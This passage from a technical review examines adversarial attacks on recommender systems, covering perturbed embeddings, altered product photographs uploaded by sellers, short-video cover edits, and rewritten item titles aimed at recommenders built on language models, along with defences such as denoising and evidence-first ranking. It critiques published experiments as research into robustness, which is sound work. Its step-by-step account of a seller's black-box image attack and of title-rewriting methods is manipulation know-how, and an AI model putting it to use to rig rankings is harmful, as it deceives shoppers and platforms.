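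However, the two numbers measure different things. Pair accuracy compares a liked item with one item drawn at random. On Gowalla, which has 52,400 venues, a liked venue that wins 99% of these comparisons still ranks below about 524 others, so it misses the top 100 and contributes nothing to NDCG@100. To reach the top 100, it has to beat about 99.8% of the catalogue.

A 5.1% fall in pair accuracy is therefore a large fall in rank. If about 5% more of the catalogue now ranks above the average training item, that item has dropped about 2,700 places. A few items may have fallen much further and many may have hardly moved, but performance on the training data clearly fell too. A model could show the same contrast between the two figures without overfitting. A fairer test would apply one measure to both sets, either pair accuracy on held-out pairs or NDCG on training items.

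He and colleagues also find it notable that a perturbation computed from a sample of training pairs does so much harm to held-out items. The harm spreads through the same similarity between items that lets the model generalise. The model ranks a held-out venue highly because its embedding suits the user in much the same way as those of the venues she has already visited. A perturbation that moves her vector away from the visited venues therefore usually moves it away from the held-out one as well.

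The drop in NDCG at a fixed ε isn't enough to determine how complicated the learned function is, because the drop depends on the model's parameters and not only on the function they compute. Embeddings can be rescaled without changing any score, so two versions of one model could make identical recommendations and show different drops.

The inference has some other support. Separate research reports a correlation between how a network's loss behaves around its trained parameters and how well the network generalises. Training methods that favour flat surroundings, where small shifts hardly raise the loss, are meant to exploit this. He and colleagues also found that further training on perturbed embeddings improved the ranking of held-out items, as one would expect if the original model had been overfitting. The 55.4% drop is compatible with overfitting but doesn't establish it. The improved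 ranking is better evidence for their conclusion because it uses accuracy on unseen data without any perturbation.

### Repeating the step

In the worked example, one step left some damage undone because the gradient changed as the vectors moved. With many triplets the gradient changes more, since pairs that have flipped gain weight and others come within reach. Researchers on image classifiers had already responded by taking many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Anelli and colleagues brought two such methods to recommender embeddings. Both repeat

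δ ← clip( δ + α · g(δ) / ‖g(δ)‖ )

where g(δ) is the gradient at the current perturbed position, α is the length of each step, and "clip" returns any entry of δ that has left the range from −ε to ε to the nearer end of that range. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from δ = 0. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from random values.

They tested both on matrix factorisation with 64-entry embeddings, trained with BPR and without any penalty on large embeddings. One dataset was a sample from the music service Last.fm with 2,847 users, 33,164 items and 935,875 interactions. The other was MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 users and 3,706 films. They set ε to 0.5 and α to a quarter of that, and scored only the top ten items for each user because they considered this closer to what customers see.

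| Last.fm, ε = 0.5 | NDCG@10 | Share left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.2033 | 100% | 0% |
| One step | 0.1216 | 60% | 40% |
| PGD, 25 steps | 0.0080 | 4% | 96% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0.0051 | 2.5% | 97.5% |

Anelli and colleagues summarise the third row by saying that PGD has a 15 times stronger impact than one step. They get this by dividing 0.1216, the score remaining after one step, by 0.0080, the score remaining after PGD. One step lowers the score by 0.0817 and 25 steps lower it by 0.1953, a ratio of 2.4.

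Both ratios are arithmetically correct, but the first becomes unstable when the remaining accuracy is near zero. Between 25 and 50 steps, PGD removed only another 1.4% of the original accuracy. Its advantage rose from 15 to 24 times by the researchers' measure, while the ratio of losses stayed at 2.4. The choice of measure also changes which dataset shows the greater benefit from repeated steps. In a summary across different numbers of steps, NDCG on MovieLens fell from 0.0447 to 0.0368 after one step and to 0.0172 under PGD. Measured by remaining accuracy, PGD was about 2 times as strong as one step on MovieLens and 12 times as strong on Last.fm. Measured by lost accuracy, it was 3.5 times as strong on MovieLens and 2.4 times as strong on Last.fm.

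They also say that after 25 steps the model performs like a random recommender and has lost everything it learned about individual users. Its NDCG of 0.0080 is still nearly sixty times the expected score of about 0.00014 for ten items chosen at random from this catalogue, although the two would be hard to tell apart on a graph that runs up to 0.2. The claim about individual users could still be true, because a recommender that shows everyone the same popular items also scores far above random. On Gowalla, for example, He and colleagues measured an NDCG@100 of 0.0428 for such a recommender, against 0.1878 for matrix factorisation. Some of the model's remaining accuracy on Last.fm may come from recommending popular items.

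The perturbation also changed how many different items appeared in at least one user's top ten. The number rose from 6,220 to 10,928 during the first 25 steps of BIM, and later fell as low as 1,948. Anelli and colleagues suggest that after 70 or more steps the model recommends a small set of items that nobody wants. The item directions derived above would help explain this. Items that few people chose keep moving towards the users who never chose them, so a few of these items could end up with high scores for almost everyone.

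PGD showed no clear advantage over BIM, although its random start makes it the stronger attack against image classifiers. The researchers attribute this to BPR computing gradients from differences between pairs, which would make the starting point matter less, but they did not test this explanation.

### Were the budgets equal?

In the formulas Anelli and colleagues print, ε limits different quantities in different methods, although they set it to 0.5 for every method and present the comparison as one at a fixed perturbation budget. In the single-step method, ε is the length of the whole change to the embedding, while BIM and PGD use it to clip the change to each entry separately.

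A vector with 64 entries, each between −0.5 and 0.5, can have a length of up to 4. Each small step has a length of ε/4 = 0.125, so 25 steps in a consistent direction produce a change of length 3.125, which is 6.25 times the length of the single step. Clipping may do little to prevent this. If each step is spread evenly over the 64 entries, each entry moves by about 0.016 per step and reaches 0.5 only after 32 steps.

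The actual lengths must be below these maxima, because the gradient changes direction as the vectors move. They could be well below, and the printed formulas may not match the code. But if the formulas are correct, the experiment compares a short perturbation with one that may be several times longer, and the difference in length alone could explain much of the extra damage. In He and colleagues' results for Gowalla, making a single step four times as long (ε = 2 instead of 0.5) increased the drop in NDCG from 26.3% to 78.0%.

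The same problem affects a second claim. Anelli and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 25, varied ε, and found that the multi-step methods did as much damage at an ε of about 0.1 as the single step did at 0.5. They conclude that repeated steps need only a fifth of the budget. But at ε = 0.1 each step has a length of 0.025, so 25 steps can cover 0.625, while the single step covers 0.5. The perturbations may therefore be similar in length, and if so, we would expect equal damage even if repeating the step offered no advantage.

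It probably does offer some. Repeated steps are stronger on images, and in the worked example the best placement within the same limits more than doubled the negative margin. What the published numbers can't show is how much of the drop from 0.1216 to 0.0080 comes from better directions and how much from greater length. A small change to the method would separate the two. After each step, the researcher would check the length of δ and shrink it if it exceeded ε:

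δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖)

Single-step and 25-step perturbations would then have the same maximum length. Alternatively, one could compare PGD with a single step of the length that PGD actually reached. *MSAP* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, again describes the magnitude as fixed and the multi-step perturbation as "much more harmful".

### How large is an ε of 0.5?

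Even if the lengths were matched, it would be unclear whether 0.5 is small. In He and colleagues' experiment, the limit ε applies separately to each of Gowalla's 106,556 user and item vectors. If it applied to all of them together, and the change were spread evenly, an ε of 1 would let each vector move by only about 0.003.

The relative size of a perturbation also depends on the length of the embeddings. He and colleagues plot the combined norm of the user and item matrices during training, and on Gowalla the axis runs from 500 to 2,500. If this is the sum of the two matrices' norms, a typical vector is between about 1 and 5 units long, and an ε of 0.5 is between a tenth and a half of that. If it is the sum of the squared norms, a typical vector is shorter than 0.2. That seems unlikely, because random noise of length 0.4, more than twice as long, lowered NDCG by only 1.6%. This rough estimate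 suggests that the perturbations are much larger in relative terms than the change to the panda photograph, which altered each pixel by less than 1% of its range.

It also makes results from different papers hard to compare. One step at ε = 0.5 reduced NDCG by 40% on Last.fm and by 26% on Gowalla. Anelli and colleagues trained without penalizing large embeddings, whereas He and colleagues tuned such a penalty, so their vectors may have had quite different lengths. The two papers also scored lists of different sizes, with ten items in one and a hundred in the other.

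Within one model, using the same ε for every user, as in the experiments above, disturbs some users mildly and others severely. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied how large a training perturbation can be before it stops helping a given user. For scores based on inner products, they derived that this limit rises with the length of the user's embedding. They plotted five Gowalla users, and each had a different limit, beyond which NDCG fell sharply. They therefore scale the perturbation budget for each user, so that a user whose embedding has the average length gets half of a common maximum, and one whose embedding is twice as long gets 73% of it.

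For one user of their model, Xu and colleagues listed the ten users with the most similar embeddings before and after a worst-direction perturbation. Only four of the original ten were still on the list afterwards. They argue that such a step can move a vector close to people with different tastes, or to a region with no real users. They chose this single user as an illustration, and they did not measure how much the perturbation reduces accuracy. Still, the example shows that a "small" change to an embedding can replace most of a user's neighbours. After such a change, the vector may no longer describe the same person, and the old ranking may no longer be right for it.

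### More recent work

The main experiments, from 2018 and 2020, both use matrix factorisation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026) still uses the same one-step calculation, applying it to recommenders whose training data stay on users' devices. At each training step, the method moves the parameters by ρ along the normalised gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. It aims to find embeddings around which the loss is flat, in the hope that they generalise better. ρ corresponds to ε, but in the general formula it limits the perturbation of the entire parameter vector rather than of each embedding.

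*Do All Nodes Benefit Equally from Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) comes closer to the original comparison. It studies AdaKG, a recommender that combines users' interactions with a knowledge graph, a network of facts about the items. AdaKG perturbs the representations learned from interactions to find the users and items whose representations are unstable. Computed perturbations gave better results than random ones on both datasets tested, which fits the geometry above. But the test concerns how well the perturbations identify unstable users and items, not how much they reduce accuracy.

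Neither paper repeats He and colleagues' experiment. The 21.2% and 55.4% figures describe a shallow model on one dataset, and nobody seems to have measured equivalent figures for the sequence models and language models that rank items in recommenders from 2025 and 2026.

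## Perturbed product images

A shop that ranks products partly by their photographs is the clearest case in which a recommender could inherit the weakness of image classifiers, because it runs each photograph through the same kind of network. The standard model of this type is Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking (VBPR), which Ruining He and Julian McAuley published in 2016. It adds a second inner product to matrix factorisation:

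s(u, i) = pᵤ · qᵢ + hᵤ · (E cᵢ)

The first term is the usual ID score, which the model learns from clicks or purchases alone. In the second, cᵢ is the feature vector that a pretrained image network computes from the item's photograph. ResNet-50, the network in most of the experiments below, produces 2,048 features just before its final classification layer. The projection matrix E compresses them to the length of an ordinary embedding, and hᵤ is a second user embedding that represents the user's visual taste. Training with the BPR loss adjusts the embeddings and E but does not change the image network.

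### From a pixel to a rank

For any one user, hᵤ and E combine into a single list of 2,048 weights, wᵤ = Eᵀhᵤ, and the visual score is simply wᵤ · cᵢ. If a change δ to the pixels moves the features by Δc, the score changes by

Δs = wᵤ · Δc ≈ wᵤ · (J δ)

where J is the Jacobian, the table of slopes that relates each feature to each pixel. The only approximation is in the image network, since everything after it is linear. An attacker who may move each pixel by at most ε, and who wants to raise this user's score, moves it in the direction given by the sign of Jᵀwᵤ.

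Suppose there were only two features, and a user has wᵤ = (0.5, −0.3). A sandal with features (1.0, 2.0) and an ID score of 0.9 has a visual score of −0.1, so its total is 0.8. If a perturbed photograph moves the features to (1.4, 1.6), the visual score rises to 0.22 and the total to 1.12. No other product's score changes, so the sandal overtakes every product with a score between 0.8 and 1.12.

For a user with the opposite taste, (−0.5, 0.3), this photograph lowers the sandal's score by 0.32. All customers see the same photograph, so a seller has to compromise between their tastes. This limit doesn't apply to the embedding perturbations in the previous section, because they change each user's vector separately.

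The ID score reduces the effect for established products, whose scores also depend on many recorded purchases. A new product has no purchases, so its rank may depend almost entirely on its photograph.

### One user and four pictures

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*. They trained VBPR on Pinterest data with ResNet-50 features, then picked one user, one test image she had interacted with, and three images she had not. VBPR ranked the right image first. After a sign-gradient step with ε = 0.007, the value in the panda example, VBPR no longer ranked it first, although a person could hardly see any difference in the pictures.

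This shows that the failure can happen. It can't show how often, since it involves one user and four images, and all four images changed at once, while a seller normally controls only her own.

The same paper reports larger measurements, but they concern something else. Tang and colleagues describe adding perturbations to "the original image", while their formula and the caption of their graph place the perturbations on the feature vector cᵢ. The budget there is the length of the change to the features:

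| Dataset | Change in VBPR's NDCG@10 at ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | −4.2% | −11.9% | −31.8% |
| Amazon, women's products | −8.7% | −30.4% | −67.7% |

Random changes to the features did little damage. About half of the test items (52.6% on Pinterest and 45.9% on Amazon) had no interactions in the training data, so the model ranked them only by their images. A shop with fewer new products would probably see smaller drops.

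Tang and colleagues offer two explanations for the pixel result. Either the small change in the pixels causes a large change in the features, or the features change only a little and the ranker is too sensitive to that change. They note that both may occur, for different images, and don't try to separate the two.

The distinction matters for the defence because the first explanation puts the fault in the image network and the second puts it in wᵤ. To tell them apart, one would measure how far each photograph's features move and compare that shift with an ordinary distance, such as that between two unaltered photographs of the same sandal. If the shift is much longer, the extractor is at fault; if it is shorter and the rank still changes greatly, the fault is in the ranker. Random feature changes of the same length would again serve as a control.

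### Making sandals read as running shoes

An attacker can also try to raise a product's ranking by making the image network misclassify its photograph. Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra did this in 2020 with an attack called TAaMR. They chose a category of products that the recommender seldom showed and perturbed the photographs so that the image network assigned them to a more popular category. The attacker needs complete knowledge of the image network and must know which categories are popular, but needs no gradient from the recommender.

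The same three researchers then ran a larger experiment with Vito Walter Anelli, using the same design. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) covers three clothing datasets and three recommenders. On Amazon Men, which has 24,379 users and 7,371 products, they perturbed the photographs of sandals so that ResNet-50 would classify them as running shoes, which the recommenders showed more than four times as often as sandals. They computed the perturbations in one step, with PGD, or with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change that produces the chosen label. They then trained a new recommender on the altered photographs.

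They repeated everything with an adversarially trained image network, one whose training included perturbed images with their correct labels. The results for VBPR are below. The feature shift is the typical length of the change to the 2,048 features, calculated from the mean squared changes they report.

| Attack on the sandals | Standard network: success | Feature shift | Sandals per top 20 | Adversarially trained network: success | Feature shift | Sandals per top 20 |
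|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.64 | – | – | 0.30 |
| One step, ε = 4/255 | 65% | 5.4 | 0.57 | 18% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| One step, ε = 8/255 | 87% | 8.6 | 0.61 | 24% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 97% | 8.7 | 1.09 | 18% | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 100% | 16.6 | 1.57 | 24% | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 89% | 6.5 | 0.60 | 48% | 2.4 | 0.67 |

Anelli and colleagues define their measure, the category hit ratio, as the share of a list that the attacked category fills. The printed values can't be shares, because some exceed 1 and they grow in proportion to the length of the list. They look like the average number of sandals per list, so a value of 0.64 for lists of twenty items would mean about two sandals in every three lists.

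With the standard network, PGD at the larger budget multiplied the number of sandals by 2.5. The one-step attack at the same budget fooled the classifier 87% of the time but slightly reduced the number of sandals, and Carlini and Wagner's method had a similar result. Fooling the classifier is therefore not enough to change the recommendations, because the recommender takes only the features as input, not the label. Anelli and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the size of the feature shift. This fits most of the table, but the one-step attack at 8/255 and PGD at 4/255 moved the features equally far and only PGD brought more sandals into the lists, so the direction of the shift must matter too.

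A pixel change of 4/255 moved the features by about 5.4, which is 27 times the largest feature budget in Tang and colleagues' table. This supports the first of their two explanations. But VBPR lost up to two thirds of its NDCG at a feature budget of only 0.2, which supports the second. The comparison suggests that both parts are fragile, though it is rough because the two groups used different catalogues and may have scaled the features differently.

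One recommender in the experiment, a factorisation machine, seemed almost immune. The strongest attack changed its category hit ratio by 8.66% on average, against 127.02% for VBPR. Anelli and colleagues attribute this to an implementation that was not designed for long feature vectors. For Amazon Men, a simpler possible explanation is that the factorisation machine had learned nothing from the photographs, so altering them could not mislead it. It found the held-out product in 0.27% of its top-20 lists, the rate expected from picking 20 of the 7,371 products at random.

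### Why a robust image network may not be enough

For VBPR on Amazon Men, the weakest attack took one step at ε = 4/255. Adversarial training protected the classifier against this attack, reducing its success rate from 65% to 18%, and the features moved about a twentieth as far. With the adversarially trained network, the attack still doubled the number of sandals per recommendation list, from 0.3028 to 0.6029.

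A robust classifier does not necessarily produce a robust ranking. A classifier is correct as long as the right label scores highest, so the features can shift a long way without causing an error. In a ranking, any movement along wᵤ changes a product's score, and a small change is enough to move it past another product with a similar score. The ranking can also depend on feature directions that the classifier ignores. ResNet-50's last layer turns 2,048 features into scores for 1,000 classes, so the features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any class score. Adversarial training on class labels gives no direct incentive to suppress movement in those directions, while E can give them weight if they help to predict purchases. Even the smaller shift of 0.26 is longer than the 0.2 at which Tang and colleagues measured their largest drop, though their shift was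 in the worst direction for the ranker.

It is less clear that these reasons explain the doubling in this experiment. All five attacks on the adversarially trained network ended between 0.59 and 0.67, although one moved the features nine times as far as another. If the perturbations had caused the rise, larger ones should have caused a larger rise. The researchers had retrained the recommender in all five cases, and the unusual value may be the 0.30 from the original run. The recommender's accuracy also suggests this. With the adversarially trained network, it found the held-out product in 1.93% of lists before the attack and in about 1.3% after the two attacks for which Anelli and colleagues report this figure. The recommender with the standard network and no attack also scored about 1.3%.

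Training the recommender several times on unaltered photographs, with different random starting points, would settle this by showing how much the number of sandals varies.

The retraining also makes this partly a poisoning attack and not pure evasion, since the altered photographs entered the training data.

The other results are mixed. With adversarially trained extractors, the attacks also raised VBPR's figure on the other two datasets, but on Amazon Men they lowered the figure for AMR, a version of VBPR that is itself trained on perturbed features. The robust extractor helped a good deal against the strongest attack, with the lists containing 0.62 sandals instead of 1.57. This comparison is approximate because each network's own labels decide which products count as sandals. The experiment suggests that a robust extractor can help but doesn't guarantee a robust recommender.

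### Attacking through the seller's own account

Anelli and colleagues assumed that the attacker could replace photographs on the shop's servers. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, instead relied on the fact that large sites such as Amazon let sellers upload photographs themselves. Their attacker is a seller who knows nothing about the recommender's parameters but knows which public image network the site uses. She can upload a photograph repeatedly and look at the result from a customer account she has created.

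This last assumption does most of the work. Attacks on unknown image classifiers often need tens of thousands of queries, because they have to find out how the output depends on every pixel. Here the seller can download the image network and compute J at home. All she lacks is the slope of the score with respect to the features, which in VBPR is exactly wᵤ. She estimates it as follows:

1. She makes 32 slightly different versions of the photograph, uploads each, and notes how much the score changes. She computes the change in the features herself.
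2. Each version gives one equation, Δc · w = Δs. There are 32 equations and 2,048 unknowns, so many solutions fit, and she takes the shortest one.
3. She combines this estimate with J and moves every pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that raises the score.
4. She repeats all this 20 times, which takes 640 uploads.

The missing equations do not matter much, and the attack even failed when Cohen and colleagues used the full 2,048 versions per step. They attribute the failure to overfitting, where the exact solution fits one random set of versions but does not carry over to others.

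Most sites show a ranking but no scores, so the seller assumes that scores fall evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom. This is wrong for the catalogue as a whole, but the assumption is close enough for versions of one photograph because they differ so little, and she needs only the sign of the result for each pixel.

Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on two Amazon datasets, with 455,412 clothing products and 224,852 electronics products. For each they drew 100 random pairs of a customer and a product. They assumed that the seller knew the customer's purchase history and had copied it to her own account. The table gives the share of pairs in which the product reached VBPR's top 20:

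| What the seller can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's parameters | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| The score | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| The complete ranking | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Before the attack the share was close to zero, as expected for a random product in such a large catalogue. At the end of the electronics column, the seller surprisingly did better when she saw less, with a share of 0.50 against 0.27. With 100 pairs that gap is too large to dismiss as chance, and Cohen and colleagues don't discuss it. It might arise because the attack uses additional invented customers, and takes extra steps against them, when the seller sees only the top of the ranking.

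The electronics results also suggest that a recommender can be vulnerable to perturbed images even if it gains little from unaltered ones. Adding photographs improved the recommender's AUC by only 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing. The 2% measures how much unaltered photographs contribute, but a computed perturbation can push the features to values that such photographs never produce. The visual term in the score has no upper limit that would contain the effect.

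Reaching many customers at once was much harder. Raising a product's score for one customer lowered it for many others, as the example of opposite tastes suggests. Cohen and colleagues got around this partly by targeting customers who were already fairly close to seeing the product. When the seller saw only the top 1% of rankings, her product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of all users. For a large shop this could still be many people, but it is far below the 91% in the first row.

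They did not test any of this on a live site, which might reject 640 new photographs of one product or take hours to update its ranking after each one.

### New products, and whether the change must be invisible

Recommenders use images largely because new products have no purchase records to learn from, which is known as the cold-start problem. Liu and Larson (2021) aimed their attack, adversarial item promotion, at this use of images. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they studied how an altered image promotes a new item at the stage where the system picks its top N candidates. For a new item, the ID term in the VBPR formula contributes nothing, so no purchase history can outweigh the photograph. The attack therefore meets the least resistance on new products, whose sellers also have the strongest motive to use it.

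All these attacks are designed to keep the change invisible. Cohen and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because noise began to show on the white backgrounds that most product photographs have. By then a pixel could have changed by up to 20 brightness levels, compared with one or two in the panda image. Yet shoppers never see the original, so the altered photograph only has to pass the site's checks and make people want the product.

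A seller who does not need to hide the change could skip gradients and use the photograph of the most popular product in the same category. When Cohen and colleagues tried this, products moved up by thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top 20. In their setting, then, the advantage of using gradients was a stronger effect on rankings rather than a less visible change.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, reached nearly the opposite result for short videos. They studied recommenders that use networks trained on images and text together to rank a new video by its cover image, its title and some of its frames. They also simulated the cropping, rescaling and compression that platforms apply to uploads, which the earlier studies had left out. Anelli and colleagues had saved their images in a lossless format because they knew that compression could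 weaken the attacks.

The simulated processing made the pixel attack ineffective. With full access to the model, the attack put videos into the top 500 for 91.5% of the targeted users before processing and for 0.6% afterwards. A video placed at random among the 19,738 in the catalogue would reach the top 500 for 2.5% of users.

Visible edits still worked. Wang and colleagues used a search program to add captions, stickers and new colours to a video's cover and hashtags to its title. The program could check the resulting ranks up to 200 times per video. The best edits raised new videos by an average of 32.0 percentile points and increased the share of targeted users with the video in their top 500 from 1.5% to 15.2%.

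Most of the gain from the captions came from finding a visible edit that the model overrated, whatever the edit meant, rather than from making a cooking video look like a gaming video to people who like games. The same search with random words gained 25.7 points, and the video rose 25.6 points for users outside the targeted group. Ordinary enhancement of the picture gained nothing.

Both findings can hold because the targets were so different. The top 500 of 19,738 videos is 2.5% of the catalogue, while the top 20 of 455,412 products is about 0.004%. Visible edits may be enough to reach the first target but not the second. The test may also have been unfair to the pixel attack. Wang and colleagues chose the visible edits by averaging over random draws of the processing, which favoured edits that survive it. They report no such averaging for the pixel attack, and a version designed to withstand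 compression might keep more of its effect.

### Cleaning and checking the photographs

Yin and colleagues propose removing the perturbation before the recommender reads the photograph. A denoising network cleans the photograph, and the usual image network then extracts the features from the cleaned version. The denoising network includes a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture to one another. The idea is that gradient perturbations are local, so the rest of the picture helps to show what a region should look like. The system also has a detector that flags altered photographs. It learns from sets of three pictures, and training pulls the cleaned version towards the original and away from the perturbed one.

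A shop could add this defense in front of an existing recommender without changing the recommender itself, which is a practical advantage over retraining the image network. Yin and colleagues tested it with VBPR on two Amazon datasets, against one-step and PGD perturbations designed to make recommendations worse in general. They report that it protected the recommender better than existing methods and detected altered images with high accuracy.

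An attacker who knows about the denoiser is harder to stop. She can treat the denoiser and the image network as one longer network and compute the gradient through both. In research on classifiers, Carlini and Wagner's attacks deceived several detectors of altered images, which gives reason to worry. Tests of this kind of defence should therefore use perturbations computed against the whole system, including the detector.

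Cleaning also assumes that there is a clean photograph to recover, as there is when someone has tampered with a genuine one. If the seller has put a large caption on her cover or staged a new photograph, there is no hidden noise to remove and no original for the detector to compare the picture with. Where ordinary compression already destroys faint perturbations, as in Wang and colleagues' simulation, a denoiser may have little left to remove.

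### Ranking new items by what is hard to fake

Wang and colleagues draw a different lesson, which is that the recommender should depend less on what the uploader can change cheaply. Their method, Evidence-First Ranking (EFR), divides an upload into claims (the cover, the title and any text on the cover) and evidence (sixteen frames from the whole video, with text blurred out). It represents a new video by the vector

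z = ẑ + γ · g · r

where ẑ comes from the frames alone and has length 1, and r comes from the claims and has a length of at most 1. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to close when the claims match nothing in the video. The score is the inner product of z with a user vector of length 1, so the claims can't move it more than γ away from the score that the frames alone would give.

This guarantee holds for every possible cover and title, whatever method the attacker uses. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that no edit can move a score by more than γ, but the limit is 2γ, because an edit can take a video from the bottom of the permitted range to the top.

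New and old videos still have to share one list. EFR ranks each kind with its own model and merges them by their percentile in that model's ranking, so the order of the established videos doesn't change. The main results, on the MicroLens-100K dataset, were:

| System | Gain from visible edits (percentile points) | Recall@100 for new videos | NDCG@10 for established videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, reads everything | 29.2 | 0.1133 | 0.0469 |
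| New videos by frames only (γ = 0) | 0 | 0.1637 | 0.0454 |
| EFR, γ = 0.02 | 5.4 | 0.1699 | 0.0451 |
| EFR, γ = 0.1 | 17.4 | 0.1556 | 0.0458 |

Recall@100 is the share of cases in which the new video a user went on to choose was in her top 100. It rose when the system stopped using covers and titles, so in this dataset these inputs made the ranking of new videos worse even without an attacker. A defence usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and here the loss was small and limited to established videos.

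Wang and colleagues highlight an 81% cut in the attacker's gain, which they got with γ = 0.02. Before seeing any results, they had chosen γ = 0.1, which cuts the gain by 40%. The simplest system, with γ = 0, removes the gain entirely and finds almost as many of the right new videos as the best version of EFR. On a second, smaller dataset, ignoring covers and titles did not improve results for new videos (0.0346 against 0.0352), so the extra accuracy depends on the data.

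The guarantee applies only to the cover and title. An uploader who replaced 5% of her video with footage from a popular one gained 3.4 points, and one who replaced half gained 23.9. Wang and colleagues argue that a recommender should respond to such a change because the video's content is different, and that recognising stolen footage is a separate problem.

It isn't obvious how to apply this to the shops in the earlier experiments. A video's cover is easy to change but its body is hard to change, whereas a sandal usually has only a few photographs, all from the seller. A shop could limit how far the visual term moves any score, as γ does, but it would have little else to rank a new sandal by. It would have to take its own photographs, which Cohen and colleagues consider impractical for catalogues of millions of items, or rely on other information that the seller can't easily alter.

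## Altered item text and recommenders built on language models

A seller can change a product's text even more easily than its photograph. Suppose a seller changes "walking" to "hiking" in the invented title "Larkfield wool walking socks, grey, 2 pairs". A buyer would still expect the same socks, but a recommender may score the two titles differently, especially for a user who has bought several things with "hiking" in their names. How much this matters depends on how the system processes the text.

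### Text as a feature and text as a prompt

In the older design, text plays the same role as the photograph in VBPR. A pretrained language model, the text encoder, turns an item's title or description into a vector, and the recommender combines this vector with the embeddings of the user and the item. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such content as auxiliary data that enriches the IDs. As with photographs, the ID embedding of an established item may outweigh this content.

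In the newer design, a language model ranks items itself. The system writes the user's history, and often a candidate item, into the model's prompt. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* treats this design separately from systems in which a language model only supplies features to a conventional ranker.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, list the inputs to four such rankers. RecFormer reads only item titles. TALLRec reads the titles of products the user rated highly and the title of a candidate, then answers yes or no to whether the user would enjoy the candidate. P5 also receives a user ID, and CoLLM receives learned features for both the user and the item. In RecFormer and TALLRec, only the title identifies the product, so no ID embedding can outweigh a change in wording.

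### How to compute a change to words

Miyato and colleagues found that words can't change by tiny amounts, and that a small change to the embedding of "walking" produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

One solution is to use the gradient only to compare real words. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding of "walking", then swapping in "hiking" changes the score by about

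g · (e_hiking − e_walking)

Suppose the embeddings are (0.3, 0.5) for "walking" and (0.6, 0.4) for "hiking", and g is (0.8, −0.2). The estimated change from replacing "walking" with "hiking" is 0.26. The same gradient gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. These estimates are rough because the linear approximation holds for short steps, and the embeddings of two words may be far apart. A researcher therefore still has to run the model on the most promising swaps.

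Without access to gradients, an attacker can try edits and keep those that raise the score. Zhang and colleagues tested four existing methods of this kind. The methods averaged 33 to 209 queries per title, fewer than the 640 uploads in the photograph attack. However, they require the ranker's output scores, which a shop doesn't normally display.

In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, Verma and Kumar (2024) trained a small language model to rewrite product descriptions. The training loss falls as the promoted products approach the top of users' lists, and a second term keeps the text fluent. Because words are discrete, the method uses gradients to adjust the language model's continuous parameters rather than the words themselves. An attacker who doesn't know the recommender's parameters first trains a surrogate model to imitate its scores.

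### What "small" means for text

Text has no natural equivalent of ε. Researchers instead require some combination of few edits, preserved meaning and fluency, and they differ in how they measure each one.

The simplest measure is the number of changed words, which averaged between 2.2 and 4.3 per title for the four search methods Zhang and colleagues tested. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, divide the number of words that appear in both titles by the number that appear in either. The two sock titles share six words out of eight, which gives 0.75 and passes the threshold of 0.7 set for beauty products, whose titles are long. The threshold is 0.3 for books and games, which have shorter titles.

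Word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. Replacing "wool" with "cotton" also gives 0.75, even though it makes the title false. Replacing "walking" with "hiking" and "grey" with "gray" keeps the title true but gives 5/9, or 0.56, which fails the stricter threshold.

To check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, researchers usually convert both texts into vectors and compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Zhao and colleagues aim for at least 0.9, but if no rewrite meets both thresholds within a fixed number of attempts, their method uses the best one found. The searches in Zhang and colleagues' study produced average similarities between 0.70 and 0.88. This check is somewhat circular because it uses one language model to test whether another has misread a title. Human judges are a better test, and Oh and colleagues report using them, but the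 other two studies do not.

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. Even unaltered product titles have high perplexity, since many are little more than strings of keywords. In the toys data that Zhang and colleagues used, the original titles had an average perplexity of 4,060. Replacing words with synonyms chosen by a search lowered the average to 3,702, so the altered titles were slightly more fluent by this measure.

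### Rewriting whole descriptions

Oh and colleagues tested their rewriting method on four recommenders that use encoded text. Their main dataset contains 28,000 users and 10,000 books from Amazon. They promoted 1% of the books and left the trained recommenders unchanged, so this is a pure evasion attack. The table gives the average rank of the promoted books; a lower number is better for the seller.

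| Recommender | Original text | Rewritten with full access | Rewritten using a surrogate | Rewritten by GPT-4, no ranking objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 | 579.4 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 | 522.8 |
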